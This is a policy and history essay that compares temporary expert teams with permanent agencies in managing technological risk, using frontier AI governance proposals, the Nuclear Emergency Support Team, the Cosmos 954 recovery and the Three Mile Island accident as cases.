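# Ad hoc expert teams and the management of new technological risks

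## Temporary expert teams and permanent agencies

When a technology fails in a way its operators and regulators did not expect, governments often gather a small group of outstanding specialists and ask them to solve the problem. They have done this after a reactor accident and an oil spill, and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccine task forces became the best-known example. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have also set up bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The latest is a White House task force set up in 2026. The practice rests on the assumption that talented people can make up for missing institutions if they arrive quickly and have a leader's backing.

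An ad hoc expert team is a temporary group of specialists brought together for one problem, with no permanent staff, budget or legal powers of its own. For example, doctors from several hospitals might confer over one patient with a baffling illness and then go back to their own wards. Standing capacity means the people, money, equipment, information and legal powers that exist before an emergency and remain after it. A town fire station, for example, has a crew on shift, a fueled engine, knowledge of where the hydrants are, and the legal power to break down a door.

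Surge capacity is the ability to add outside experts to government within days or weeks, much as a hospital might bring in agency nurses and off-duty surgeons after a major accident. A reserve is one way to provide it. This is a list of vetted and trained experts who keep their ordinary jobs and whom the government can call up. Volunteer lifeboat crews work in a similar way, training together in the evenings and leaving their jobs when there is an emergency. A reserve still needs permanent staff to keep the list and run the drills.

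Disaster researchers make similar distinctions. Boin and 't Hart (2010), in *Organising for Effective Emergency Management*, use a typology that Russell Dynes published in 1970. Dynes classified organisations by whether responding to disasters is part of their regular work and whether they can respond through their existing structure. Fire services meet both conditions. Schools and tax offices keep their structure but take on unfamiliar tasks, while the Red Cross does familiar work but has to grow suddenly. "Emergent" organisations have a new structure and a new task. Ad hoc expert teams are normally of this type, so their members have to learn about the problem while they learn to work as an organisation.

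### The case for temporary teams

Samuel Hammond made the argument for AI in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then expected a system that could compete with a college-educated person on most tasks by 2026; two years earlier they had expected it around 2040. Hammond thought this left policymakers no time for "a drawn-out interagency process" or the public comment period that normally precedes new rules. He wanted a project outside the usual regulatory process that would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and cooperate on safety research. It would use their talent to build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks, and the most dangerous training runs would be allowed only there. It would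 also give outside researchers access to large models and the government its own computing platform. He did not see money as an obstacle, since the Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in today's dollars and the highest estimate for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was $200 million.

Temporary teams are attractive partly because they are fast, and partly because governments struggle to hire and keep technical people. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, cites a survey in which 87% of US government leaders saw significant AI resource gaps in their agencies, and half of agencies reported that earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. For a researcher, a few months' leave from a company or university is a much smaller commitment than a civil service career, and the people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company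 that trained it.

Research on crises gives some support for freeing teams from routine procedure. Boin and 't Hart found that heavily centralised responses break down in fast-moving disasters, because responders send requests up the hierarchy and wait for orders. Effective responses in extreme conditions tend to be improvised and to run through networks. Boin and 't Hart are also sceptical of the usual permanent remedy, reorganising agencies. The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 apparently contributed to the failed response to Hurricane Katrina. A temporary team at least avoids the years of disruption that a merger causes.

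A temporary team can also draw on backing from the top. Officials who might leave an ordinary request for data unanswered for a month will probably answer a president's personal appointee the same day. Hammond, however, wanted compulsion as well as access and prestige. He dismissed White House meetings with AI executives as "tea and biscuits" and called for disclosure rules covering every AI company in US jurisdiction. Compulsion on that scale would very likely need legislation, and the data centres would need land, electricity and years of upkeep. Since most of what Hammond described is standing capacity, built quickly and outside existing agencies, his essay is a good argument for urgency but a weaker one for relying on a temporary team.

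### What the Manhattan Project comparison leaves out

Hammond conceded that the Manhattan Project analogy was imperfect. He used it mainly against people who wanted to pause AI research, since the wartime project set out to master atomic weapons, not to slow their development. The comparison is misleading because people remember the project's brilliant physicists and forget its factories. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) describes the path from table-top science in 1939 to a full nuclear weapons production system by late summer 1945. A writer in The National Interest (2025) likewise objected that the bomb was not the product of three years' work.

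Those physicists had years, a very large budget and a goal that stayed fixed. People who respond to an accident have hours or weeks, often do not know what has broken, and work on equipment that belongs to someone else. Ownership matters particularly for AI. President Trump's November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission, a campaign to use AI for scientific discovery, described the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, replied that Washington was now standing in line as a customer for technology it did not control. The wartime government, by contrast, owned the plants where its contractors worked.

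In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that anyone seeking a nuclear precedent for managing risk should look to the years after 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the test ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Moscow and Washington took about a quarter of a century to assemble. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the ban on atmospheric testing. This was not a crash programme, and some of it went wrong. Watney thinks the same period's caution made nuclear energy almost unbuildable for a generation.

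### The case against

A new team starts without most of what it needs. It knows only what the owner chooses to share about the failing system. It has no right of its own to enter a site, demand a document or order a shutdown, and it has only the laboratories and instruments its members can borrow. The members may never have met the officials who have to act on their advice.

Boin and 't Hart's review suggests that this lack of working relationships causes much of the damage. Emergent organisations tend to have ambiguous mandates and unclear lines of authority, and they join many older bodies already at work. Disaster researchers call the open rivalry that can follow the "battle of the Samaritans". Trust between individuals helps them work around the confusion, but it has to exist beforehand. Even the Incident Command System, a coordination method that American firefighters developed and other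 emergency services adopted, works best where it builds on existing relationships.

Trust also disappears when key people leave a permanent agency. Boin and 't Hart think that governments overrate formal structures and equipment compared with leadership, training and network-building. Their evidence consists mostly of case studies and small comparisons, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested these practices on large samples. It supports preparation more firmly than it supports permanent agencies or any other kind of organisation.

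The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone can step in once certain systems start to fail. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow developed what became normal accident theory, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the verdict that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In Perrow's terms, a system is interactively complex when its parts affect each other in ways nobody can predict, and tightly coupled when a fault spreads faster than people can understand it. In a system with both properties, accidents are inevitable, or "normal". On this view, replacing the operators with cleverer people during the emergency would achieve little. Extra safeguards can make a complex system harder to understand, and an extra layer of advisers might well do the same.

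Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed the record of these "high-reliability organisations" to habits. Staff look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and in a crisis defer to whoever has the most experience of the equipment, even if that means breaking the rules. This theory is more hopeful than Perrow's, but it gives little reason for optimism about a team of strangers, because people acquire such habits by working together for years and a newly arrived eminent scientist seldom has the most experience of the equipment.

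In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and commercial flying was remarkably safe. He placed manufacturing among the safer systems, although oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. If risk depends on design choices like these, the best chance to prevent an accident comes long before it happens, when someone with knowledge and authority can still change the design but no ad hoc team exists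 yet.

A temporary team also disbands when its assignment ends. Its members go back to their jobs and take with them their contacts, their half-finished methods and the unrecorded reasons for the team's decisions. Watney counts organisational memory among the things that separate an institution from a loose collection of "heroic individuals".

### The belief in hidden competence

Some people think that government is less weak than it looks, because a hidden elite group would take over in a real emergency. Online discussions sometimes call this the "hypercompetence" theory. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism ("EA") movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, argues for a careful version limited to intelligence agencies. It argues that outsiders see a biased sample, because badly run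 offices have high turnover and many former employees who can describe them, while the best units keep their staff and their secrets. It is therefore a mistake to judge a whole agency by a few mediocre officials.

The reasoning about samples is sound, but it shows only that hidden competence could exist. The post acknowledges that there is little good data either way. Governments have concealed large technical efforts such as the Manhattan Project, but even that project left a trace when leading physicists stopped publishing on fission. Comparable signs of a secret AI effort might be well-known researchers disappearing from public work, large unexplained purchases of chips, or declassified files showing that secret staff identified a danger before the companies did.

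Evidence against hidden competence would include officials depending on private firms for basic technical knowledge and, above all, a grave emergency in which nobody better than the visible team turned up. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes a federal government falling behind the private sector in its use of AI. This is some evidence against hidden competence, but less than it seems, because the theory allows for visible weakness. The post even suggests that posing as an incompetent bureaucrat is excellent camouflage, but explaining every failure that way would make the theory impossible to disprove.

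A commenter on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know or not know anything so complicated, although particular teams inside it may. Even a secret group of brilliant people would need access to the damaged plant or the misbehaving model, and the authority to give orders there.

### Five questions

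A team thus needs more than skill. Teams from very different emergencies can be compared by asking whether each had the information, expertise, authority and tools it needed, and what remained after it dissolved.

Without information about the actual state of a reactor or an AI model, even excellent specialists have to guess what problem they are solving. More data does not always help, though, and Boin and 't Hart describe leaders who paralysed a response by waiting for a complete picture. A team needs to learn enough in time and be able to check what the owner tells it.

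The fame of a team's members can hide their lack of expertise in the subject they need to examine. Mittelsteadt's example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote 104 pages, which explained in detail how to run the resource but spent only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt considers that problem an economic one, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, and doubts that it does in most cases. Whether or not that doubt is justified, the task force lacked the people to examine the question.

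A team's authority determines whether a correct diagnosis leads to action. A company can ignore good advice from a team that has no authority, but a team with a great deal of it can overrule the operators who understand the equipment, a danger that research on high-reliability organisations highlights. Tools also limit what a team can do. A government can buy or borrow some of them within a day but needs years for others, such as a secure facility for testing dangerous models.

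A temporary team may leave behind a law, a trained staff, a tested method or only a report, and this determines where the response to the next emergency starts. Watney observes that American policy tends to change in bursts, as when the launch of Sputnik led to the creation of NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year. At such moments legislators use whatever ideas are ready, so a team that achieved little during a crisis may still do a lot of good by leaving a workable plan. However, the next administration may dismantle whatever the team built.

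### Why famous emergencies mislead

Well-known disasters are a poor sample of how governments have managed technological risk. The textbook *Risk and Crisis Management* points out that when prevention works, "nothing actually happens", and that risk managers therefore struggle to justify their existence. An agency that prevents accidents has little evidence to support its budget requests, which may be part of the reason governments lack standing capacity when they need it.

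The research on accidents has the same weakness. Leveson and colleagues complain that the two schools argued largely from examples, and that either side could cite the same near misses with nuclear weapons, as proof of luck or of sound defences. Perrow admitted that he may have judged how tightly coupled some industries were from their accident records, which would make his argument circular. Bourrier (2011) recounts that researchers in the other school decided at the outset which organisations counted as highly reliable and then studied those.

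Famous cases can make temporary teams look better or worse than they are. These cases mostly show permanent agencies when they failed, which flatters the outsiders who came to help. But those outsiders also tend to get problems that everyone else has already failed to solve, so a poor result may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the team. A handful of cases can show how a missing legal power or instrument changed what happened, but not how often either kind of organisation succeeds.

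## The Nuclear Emergency Support Team, 1974 to today

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team, or NEST, is a reserve of specialists that the US government calls on to search for a hidden nuclear bomb, assess a damaged warhead or measure radiation after an accident. Most of its members work at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. NEST replaced an ad hoc expert team drawn from the same laboratories, which makes the two easy to compare, since any difference between them probably has little to do with talent.

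### The Boston threat

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a particular spot. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, recounts that William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was told to assemble a team and search the city. According to Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two officials at the agency that runs NEST, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the scientists and their equipment arrived at different airports, and the team had no power drills to install radiation detectors in its rented vans. Some members missed their flights, and according to Michigan Public (2024) the team never entered Boston. The FBI left a bag of fake banknotes, nobody collected it, and officials concluded that the threat was a hoax.

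Gerald Ford, who became president that August, was appalled. In November the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, gave its Nevada office permanent responsibility for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and responding to bomb threats. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team ("Support" replaced "Search" after 2001). Congress did not learn of the team for three years. Officials acknowledged it publicly in 1977, because the team would have to work with local police and politicians who needed to know it existed.

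### How the reserve works

NEST's members spend most of their time on ordinary laboratory work such as weapons design, radiation safety or computing. They agree to deploy in a crisis, take part in exercises and serve on duty rosters called "watch bills", so that someone is always available. Weapons work already requires a security clearance, so the government does not have to vet these people during an emergency. Some members also design the team's instruments, and by 1978 Los Alamos had built a neutron detector that fitted into a suitcase. Reed writes in an American Physical Society newsletter that response teams are on call around the clock at several sites, with equipment that NEST builds and stores in advance.

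Much of NEST's work is deciding when not to deploy. Between 1974 and 1996 it evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents, and Richelson found that only about a dozen required a deployment. A group based at the Livermore laboratory judged whether a threat was credible. In 1979 someone stole low-enriched uranium from a General Electric plant in North Carolina and sent a letter demanding $100,000. NEST scientists and a psycholinguist at Syracuse University studied the letter and correctly inferred that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. As of 1986 this was the only known extortion case involving real radioactive material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*.

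When a team does go, most of the experts stay at the laboratories. People in the field send them images of a suspicious device, and weapons experts there advise on how to disable it. In the early years, the field team sent the images with a slow fax machine attached to a pay phone. NEST only advises. The FBI leads the response to a nuclear threat inside the United States, and the State Department leads the American response abroad.

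### Cosmos 954 and Operation Morning Light

NEST's first foreign deployment was a search for the remains of Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a reactor containing about 45 kg of enriched uranium. Dean and Lackenbauer (2018), in *Operation Morning Light*, trace the American preparations to 7 November 1977, when trackers noticed that the satellite's orbit was decaying. On 19 December the National Security Council formed a working group and put the Energy Department's emergency teams on alert. The Soviet government replied to American questions that the reactor should burn up but that parts of it might reach the ground. By 22 January 1978 NEST's equipment was aboard four military transport aircraft, and its people were on two hours' notice.

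Canada learned of the danger only on about 19 January, and many of the agencies that had to respond got less than a day's notice. Some heard only after the satellite had broken up over the Northwest Territories on the morning of 24 January. President Carter offered help, Prime Minister Trudeau accepted at once, and NEST specialists, who had been preparing for roughly seven weeks, arrived that day. The American contingent peaked at 120 people. Canada supplied about 250 military personnel, 13 aircraft and 30 scientists.

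Analysts first used computer models of the re-entry to mark out a search strip 600 km long and 50 km wide. Hercules transport aircraft then flew a grid pattern over it at 1,000 feet, on missions of 12 to 14 hours. They carried gamma-ray spectrometers, which measure the energy of radiation and so help distinguish reactor debris from natural uranium in the rock. By 28 January the aircraft had covered the whole strip at least once. Computers in vans on the ground checked the recordings for "hits", but each hour of flying took four hours to analyse, and a backlog soon built up. A helicopter with its own detector then located each source and dropped a coloured streamer, and a second helicopter brought three people to pick up the debris.

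Some of the most useful equipment came from outside NEST. The Geological Survey of Canada's spectrometer recorded the first hits. The survey had worked on such instruments since the mid-1960s to map rock and find minerals (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Operation Morning Light (1978)*). An American aircraft built to detect nuclear explosions found nothing. Two men travelling by dog sled came across one of the best-known pieces by accident, but according to Power and Keeling's *Cleaning up Cosmos* (2018), most of the debris fell as particles about the size of pepper grains, which nobody could find without special equipment.

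Dean and Lackenbauer put the search area at 24,000 square kilometres, while Tilden and Boyd put it closer to 39,000. The debris spread over 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Canadian government's page *COSMOS 954*. The teams recovered about 65 kg of the 3,500 kg satellite, less than 2% of its mass, and an estimated 0.1% of its power source. Scientists concluded that much of the reactor core had vaporised high in the atmosphere, so there was less of it left to find. One group of recovered metal rods and cylinders gave off more than 100 roentgens an hour, and a health physicist on the search said that holding a piece twice as radioactive for two hours would probably kill a person. The Soviet government refused to say how many rods the satellite had carried, so nobody could tell whether any were still in the snow.

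Canada billed the Soviet Union $6.1 million and accepted $3 million in 1981. Neither sum measures what the two governments spent.

The last Americans left in March, and the clean-up continued until October. Canadian officers then ran short of civilian scientists. Many of the replacements had related skills but less specific training, and they rotated so quickly that "rarely did a familiar face return". In their report, the officers called the operation an "unmitigated success" given the cold and the distances, but acknowledged that work had become less efficient after NEST went home. They recommended that Canada set up a way to call up its own experts from industry and universities. The operation is good evidence for the value of trained people and stored equipment, but it is little evidence of how NEST would cope with a sudden emergency, because NEST had seven weeks' warning, which is rare.

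### Failures and reforms

In August 1980 an extortionist left a homemade bomb containing nearly half a tonne of dynamite in a casino near Lake Tahoe. Technicians from NEST, the FBI and the military studied it for more than 30 hours, X-rayed it and tried to cut its detonators away from the dynamite with a shaped charge. The bomb went off and destroyed much of the evacuated building. It contained nothing nuclear, but NEST's leaders realised that they could not have disarmed a nuclear device with similar booby traps. They spent the following years improving their imaging and disabling equipment.

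Exercises exposed other problems. In October 1994 more than 800 people from NEST, the FBI and other agencies took part in Mirage Gold, a search for mock nuclear devices in New Orleans. They found and disarmed two, and the official write-up was positive. But in a memo of January 1995 Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official responsible for NEST, accused the organisers of trying to "stack the deck" by placing NEST's equipment nearby in advance and leaking the location of a device. Responders had also failed to recognise captured drawings of a bomb's firing system, and the organisers had left out state and local police.

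Beers asked for a full review, and a team led by Duane Sewell, a former Livermore official, finished it that July. The agencies then improved their coordination and joint exercises. A Senate committee concluded in 1996 that NEST was "clearly a national asset" that no other organisation could duplicate, because of the laboratories' scientific abilities and field experience. This assessment of NEST's skill did not establish whether the team would reach a real bomb in time.

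Slow response was a weakness of the original design. An Energy Department official quoted in SourceWatch's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* explained that the founders had expected an extortion threat to allow several days for planning. A terrorist who simply wants to detonate a bomb may leave no time to plan. In 2005 the government placed teams in several cities with equipment meant to delay a device until specialists arrived. Since 2018 NEST has also trained regional FBI teams to disable devices themselves, with live guidance from the laboratories.

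### The team today

NEST is now an umbrella organisation for several older response units, including one for accidents with American nuclear weapons. It has two helicopters and three aeroplanes for measuring radiation, and it supports FBI teams in more than a dozen cities. Its searchers scan about a dozen major public events a year, such as the Super Bowl. In 1996 it could send up to 600 people and 150 tons of equipment, but it has become more secretive since 2001. Tilden and Boyd gave its annual budget as $260 million in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports a request of $2.39 billion for the account that includes nuclear counterterrorism, but that account also pays for efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

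The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs NEST, abruptly dismissed staff in February 2025, though accounts of the number differ. In *How DOGE detonated a crisis at a highly sensitive nuclear weapons agency*, a Washington Post report on cuts driven by the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, Halper and Natanson counted 314 people, most of whom soon got their jobs back. NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that it had issued 177 notices and withdrawn 150 of them.

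The cuts do not seem to have directly damaged NEST. None of the 27 posts that NNSA finally cut was in a counterterrorism or emergency response office. NNSA also barred NEST's seven federal team leads from a government-wide resignation scheme because their work was critical and their training took so long. The cuts did not apply to the laboratories' contractors, who supply most of NEST's volunteers.

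The wider agency did not recover fully. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025) reported that managers could not reach all the reinstated staff and that some were unsure about returning. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that the agency's federal workforce had shrunk by 11.9% from its peak of 1,991, mainly because staff retired or resigned and very few were hired. The smaller workforce could still weaken NEST, because federal staff organise its volunteers.

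### The five questions

NEST's weakest point is information, because it usually depends on others to tell it where to look. In October 2001 a CIA source warned that terrorists might be bringing a nuclear weapon to New York. NEST and the FBI repeatedly drove detector vans past more than 900 sites and kept some form of search going for almost four years without finding anything. In 2005 a container set off a radiation alarm at a port in Sri Lanka but sailed before anyone could examine it. Indian authorities reported that they had inspected the most likely container and found nothing, so NEST teams boarded several other ships. Officials later checked the container in India again with better instruments and found a harmless industrial radiation source.

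The team has plenty of expertise, and its members know the equipment from daily use, but it depends on others for its authority. After a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas in 1980, the commander of a military disposal team wanted to drag the warhead out of a ditch with a chain and told the "eggheads" to get out of the way. The scientists, from a group that later became part of NEST, insisted on X-raying the warhead first and got their way. Soldiers and FBI agents give such advice more weight when they already train with the advisers.

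NEST owns most of the tools it needs and can fit them to other organisations' vehicles, as it did with American military aircraft in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The organisation, its instruments and its trained members remain in place after each deployment. But it has never faced a real terrorist nuclear bomb, so the evidence about its most important task comes from exercises, including one that its overseer considered rigged.

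### What makes the reserve possible

NEST can do so much with a budget of $260 million because other programmes already pay for the experts it needs. NNSA oversees about 70,000 contractor personnel and spends $25 billion a year, mostly on maintaining nuclear weapons, which requires a large permanent staff who understand them. NEST pays for the extra training, equipment and readiness. The government also owns the laboratories and controls the classified information, so it does not have to ask a competitor's employees for help, as a proposed AI reserve corps might.

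The threat also changes slowly. Plutonium and enriched uranium emit the same radiation as they did in 1974, and a scientist who trained on a detector ten years ago can still use most of what they learned. The politics and tactics of terrorism have changed faster, but NEST still had time to adapt. The decision to base teams in several cities came four years after the attacks of September 2001, and the regional FBI teams began learning to disable a bomb themselves 13 years after that.

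## Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water and partly melted. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects. The Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, already had legal powers, a large technical staff and an emergency centre, so the government did not have to improvise an organisation as it had in Boston five years earlier. Even so, the NRC misunderstood the state of the reactor for days and raised two false alarms.

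### How the reactor lost its cooling

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the hot core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. This water heats water in a separate loop, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The water around the core grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling.

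The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Emergency pumps started automatically and would probably have kept the core covered. But the operators had no instrument that measured the water level around the core. They relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency flow sharply. By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., more than a third of the cooling water had escaped. About half of the core eventually melted.

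Signs of serious damage appeared that morning. Some temperature sensors in the core read above 2,000°F, but supervisors thought the sensors were faulty. Early that afternoon, hydrogen burned inside the containment building, the concrete shell around the reactor. People in the control room heard a thud and saw the pressure jump, and most of them put it down to an electrical fault or some other minor cause. Nobody saw the wrecked core until 1982, when engineers lowered a camera into the reactor.

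The most useful information came from an incident 18 months earlier. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. In February 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants before the accident. The NRC had also looked into the Davis-Besse incident but did not alert other operators. Even a brilliant team arriving on 28 March could have done little about this failure to share information.

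### The evacuation advice of 30 March

The plant telephoned the NRC's regional office shortly after 7 a.m. on Wednesday, but the office had not yet opened and an answering service took the message. Inspectors reached the site at about 10 a.m. Senior staff at the emergency centre in Bethesda, Maryland, had to follow events over crowded telephone lines, and their information was often third-hand. Thursday was calmer until that evening, when a sample of cooling water showed that the fuel was badly damaged.

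On Friday morning operators released radioactive gas from a tank to relieve its pressure. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour about 130 feet above the plant's stack, though radiation at ground level was far lower. In Bethesda, an NRC official had just estimated that people on the ground would receive, by coincidence, the same 1,200 millirems an hour if a different set of tanks was leaking continuously. When the helicopter reading arrived, the senior staff took it as confirmation of that estimate without establishing where it had been measured.

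Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. A county emergency director told radio listeners to prepare to leave, while the state's radiation experts told Governor Richard Thornburgh that there was no reason to. Thornburgh telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who withdrew the advice. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that he and Thornburgh were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". The governor then asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. Shortly after noon he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, partly because Hendrie had said he would want his own family out if his wife were pregnant. About 144,000 people left their homes in the following days.

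### Carter sends Harold Denton

President Carter, who had worked on nuclear propulsion as a naval officer, called Hendrie that morning and asked for one senior official to take charge at the site. Hendrie suggested Harold Denton, who ran the NRC office that licensed reactors. Denton had been in the Bethesda emergency centre that morning and had supported the mistaken evacuation advice. He flew to the plant by helicopter that afternoon as Carter's personal representative, with about a dozen of his staff.

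That evening, according to PBS, the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". The utility, the NRC's headquarters and the state had been giving reporters conflicting accounts. The White House made Denton the only federal source on the condition of the reactor, left decisions about evacuation to Thornburgh, and had the utility stop giving its own technical briefings. Denton spoke plainly, admitted what he did not know, and quickly won the trust of the governor and the press.

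### The hydrogen error

By Friday, engineers believed that about 1,000 cubic feet of gas had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. At very high temperatures, the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel react with steam and release hydrogen. The engineers worried at first that the bubble would expand as the pressure fell and push water away from the core. On Saturday Hendrie raised a second danger, that the bubble might explode and break open the vessel if enough oxygen mixed with the hydrogen.

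Roger Mattson, a senior NRC safety official, had his staff and outside laboratories estimate how much oxygen was in the bubble. They started, correctly, from radiolysis, the splitting of water into hydrogen and oxygen by radiation, and could estimate its rate from the radiation in the core. They then assumed that the oxygen would escape into the bubble and accumulate there. On this basis, Mattson's group estimated on Sunday that oxygen already made up about 5% of the gas, roughly enough for it to burn, and was increasing by about one percentage point a day.

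They had left out the reverse reaction, in which radiation makes hydrogen and oxygen recombine into water. When the water contains plenty of dissolved hydrogen, this reaction keeps almost all free oxygen from building up. Operators of pressurised reactors add hydrogen to the cooling water for this purpose, since oxygen corrodes metal. The damaged reactor contained far more hydrogen than usual.

On Saturday evening, before anyone had checked the calculation, the Associated Press reported that the bubble might become explosive within two days, citing an NRC source. Denton told reporters there was no immediate danger, and Carter announced that he would visit the next day.

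Victor Stello, another senior NRC engineer, had come to Pennsylvania with Denton on Friday and was sure the calculation was wrong. According to the screenwriter Mike Gray's account on PBS, Mattson confronted him on Sunday while they waited for Carter, and they had not settled their heated argument when the president entered the plant. Meanwhile, NRC staff had been calling reactor manufacturers and the laboratories that design the Navy's reactors, whose specialists supported Stello. By late that afternoon the NRC knew that the bubble could not explode.

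Honekamp, Gordon and colleagues later found, in *An Analysis of the Hydrogen Bubble Concerns in the Three-Mile Island Unit-2*, that, contrary to newspaper reports, the bubble could not have kept growing from Friday to Sunday. They also showed that Stello's argument needed a qualification. The cooling water boiled during the first 16 hours, and steam can carry hydrogen and oxygen away before they recombine. In the worst case, radiolysis during those hours produced both gases in the proportions found in water.

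A June 1979 NRC memo to Mattson said that some, "if not most", of the supposed hydrogen might have been steam. Engineers had inferred the bubble's size from how easily the system's contents compressed, and steam also compresses. The memo added that the known ways of removing hydrogen probably could not explain how fast the bubble had seemed to shrink.

On Monday Denton announced that the bubble was much smaller, but the NRC did not clearly tell the public that the explosion scare had been a mistake. Many people went on believing that the reactor had nearly blown up.

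### What Denton's success depended on

Denton's skill made a difference. He could translate between engineers and politicians, and he stayed calm when the Associated Press story caused alarm. But most of his advantages came from the NRC. His staff knew the reactor's design because they had licensed it, and the NRC's legal power over the utility's licence made the utility take his requests seriously. The utility's operators, not Denton, ran the reactor, with help from dozens of engineers the utility had called in from across the industry. These engineers were also an ad hoc expert team, and a useful one because they already understood this kind of equipment.

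Carter's backing gave Denton the right to speak for the whole federal government, and direct telephone lines to the White House when ordinary lines around Harrisburg were jammed. Moving to the site also helped, because he could question the operators himself. A few hours earlier, in Bethesda, he had complained that the NRC seemed always to be second-guessing from third-hand information.

The hydrogen error is harder to fit into an argument for permanent agencies, because the NRC's own staff made it. Eminent outside scientists might have made the same mistake or caught it sooner. The NRC corrected it within about a day because Stello was willing to contradict a colleague and the staff knew which laboratories to call.

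### The Kemeny Commission

On 11 April Carter set up a commission of 12 people under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its members included a governor, a trade union leader, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering and a woman who lived near the plant. The commission was temporary, with a six-month term and its own staff, but Congress gave it the power to compel testimony. Its staff took more than 150 sworn depositions. This power let the commission establish how the warning about Davis-Besse had gone astray inside Babcock & Wilcox, something a team dependent on voluntary cooperation might never have learned.

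The commission reported in October. It found that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if the operators had not cut the emergency cooling. But it did not put most of the blame on them, because their training was poor, their instructions were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. The deeper cause was a widespread belief that the plants were already safe enough. The NRC had concentrated on licensing new reactors and on dramatic accidents such as a large burst pipe. It had paid less attention to small failures that operators could make worse, and had no systematic way to learn from incidents at working plants.

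The commission concluded that the NRC, "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes", could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power, including sole charge of the agency's emergency response. The commission did not call for a halt to nuclear power.

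Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that these recommendations were much weaker than the criticism that led to them. Reorganising a bureaucracy does not change its incentives, and nothing in the reforms gave the NRC a reason to care about cheap, low-carbon electricity. This is a fair criticism of the proposal for a single administrator, but it applies less well to the changes that gave the regulator information it had lacked.

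### The permanent changes

The NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants in 1978, though not at Three Mile Island. After the accident it extended the scheme to every site. Resident inspectors have offices at the plant and can walk into the control room unannounced, and the NRC moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The NRC also began staffing its operations centre around the clock, with dedicated telephone lines to every reactor. From the early 1990s, plants also had to provide a computer link to send the NRC temperature, pressure and radiation readings in an emergency.

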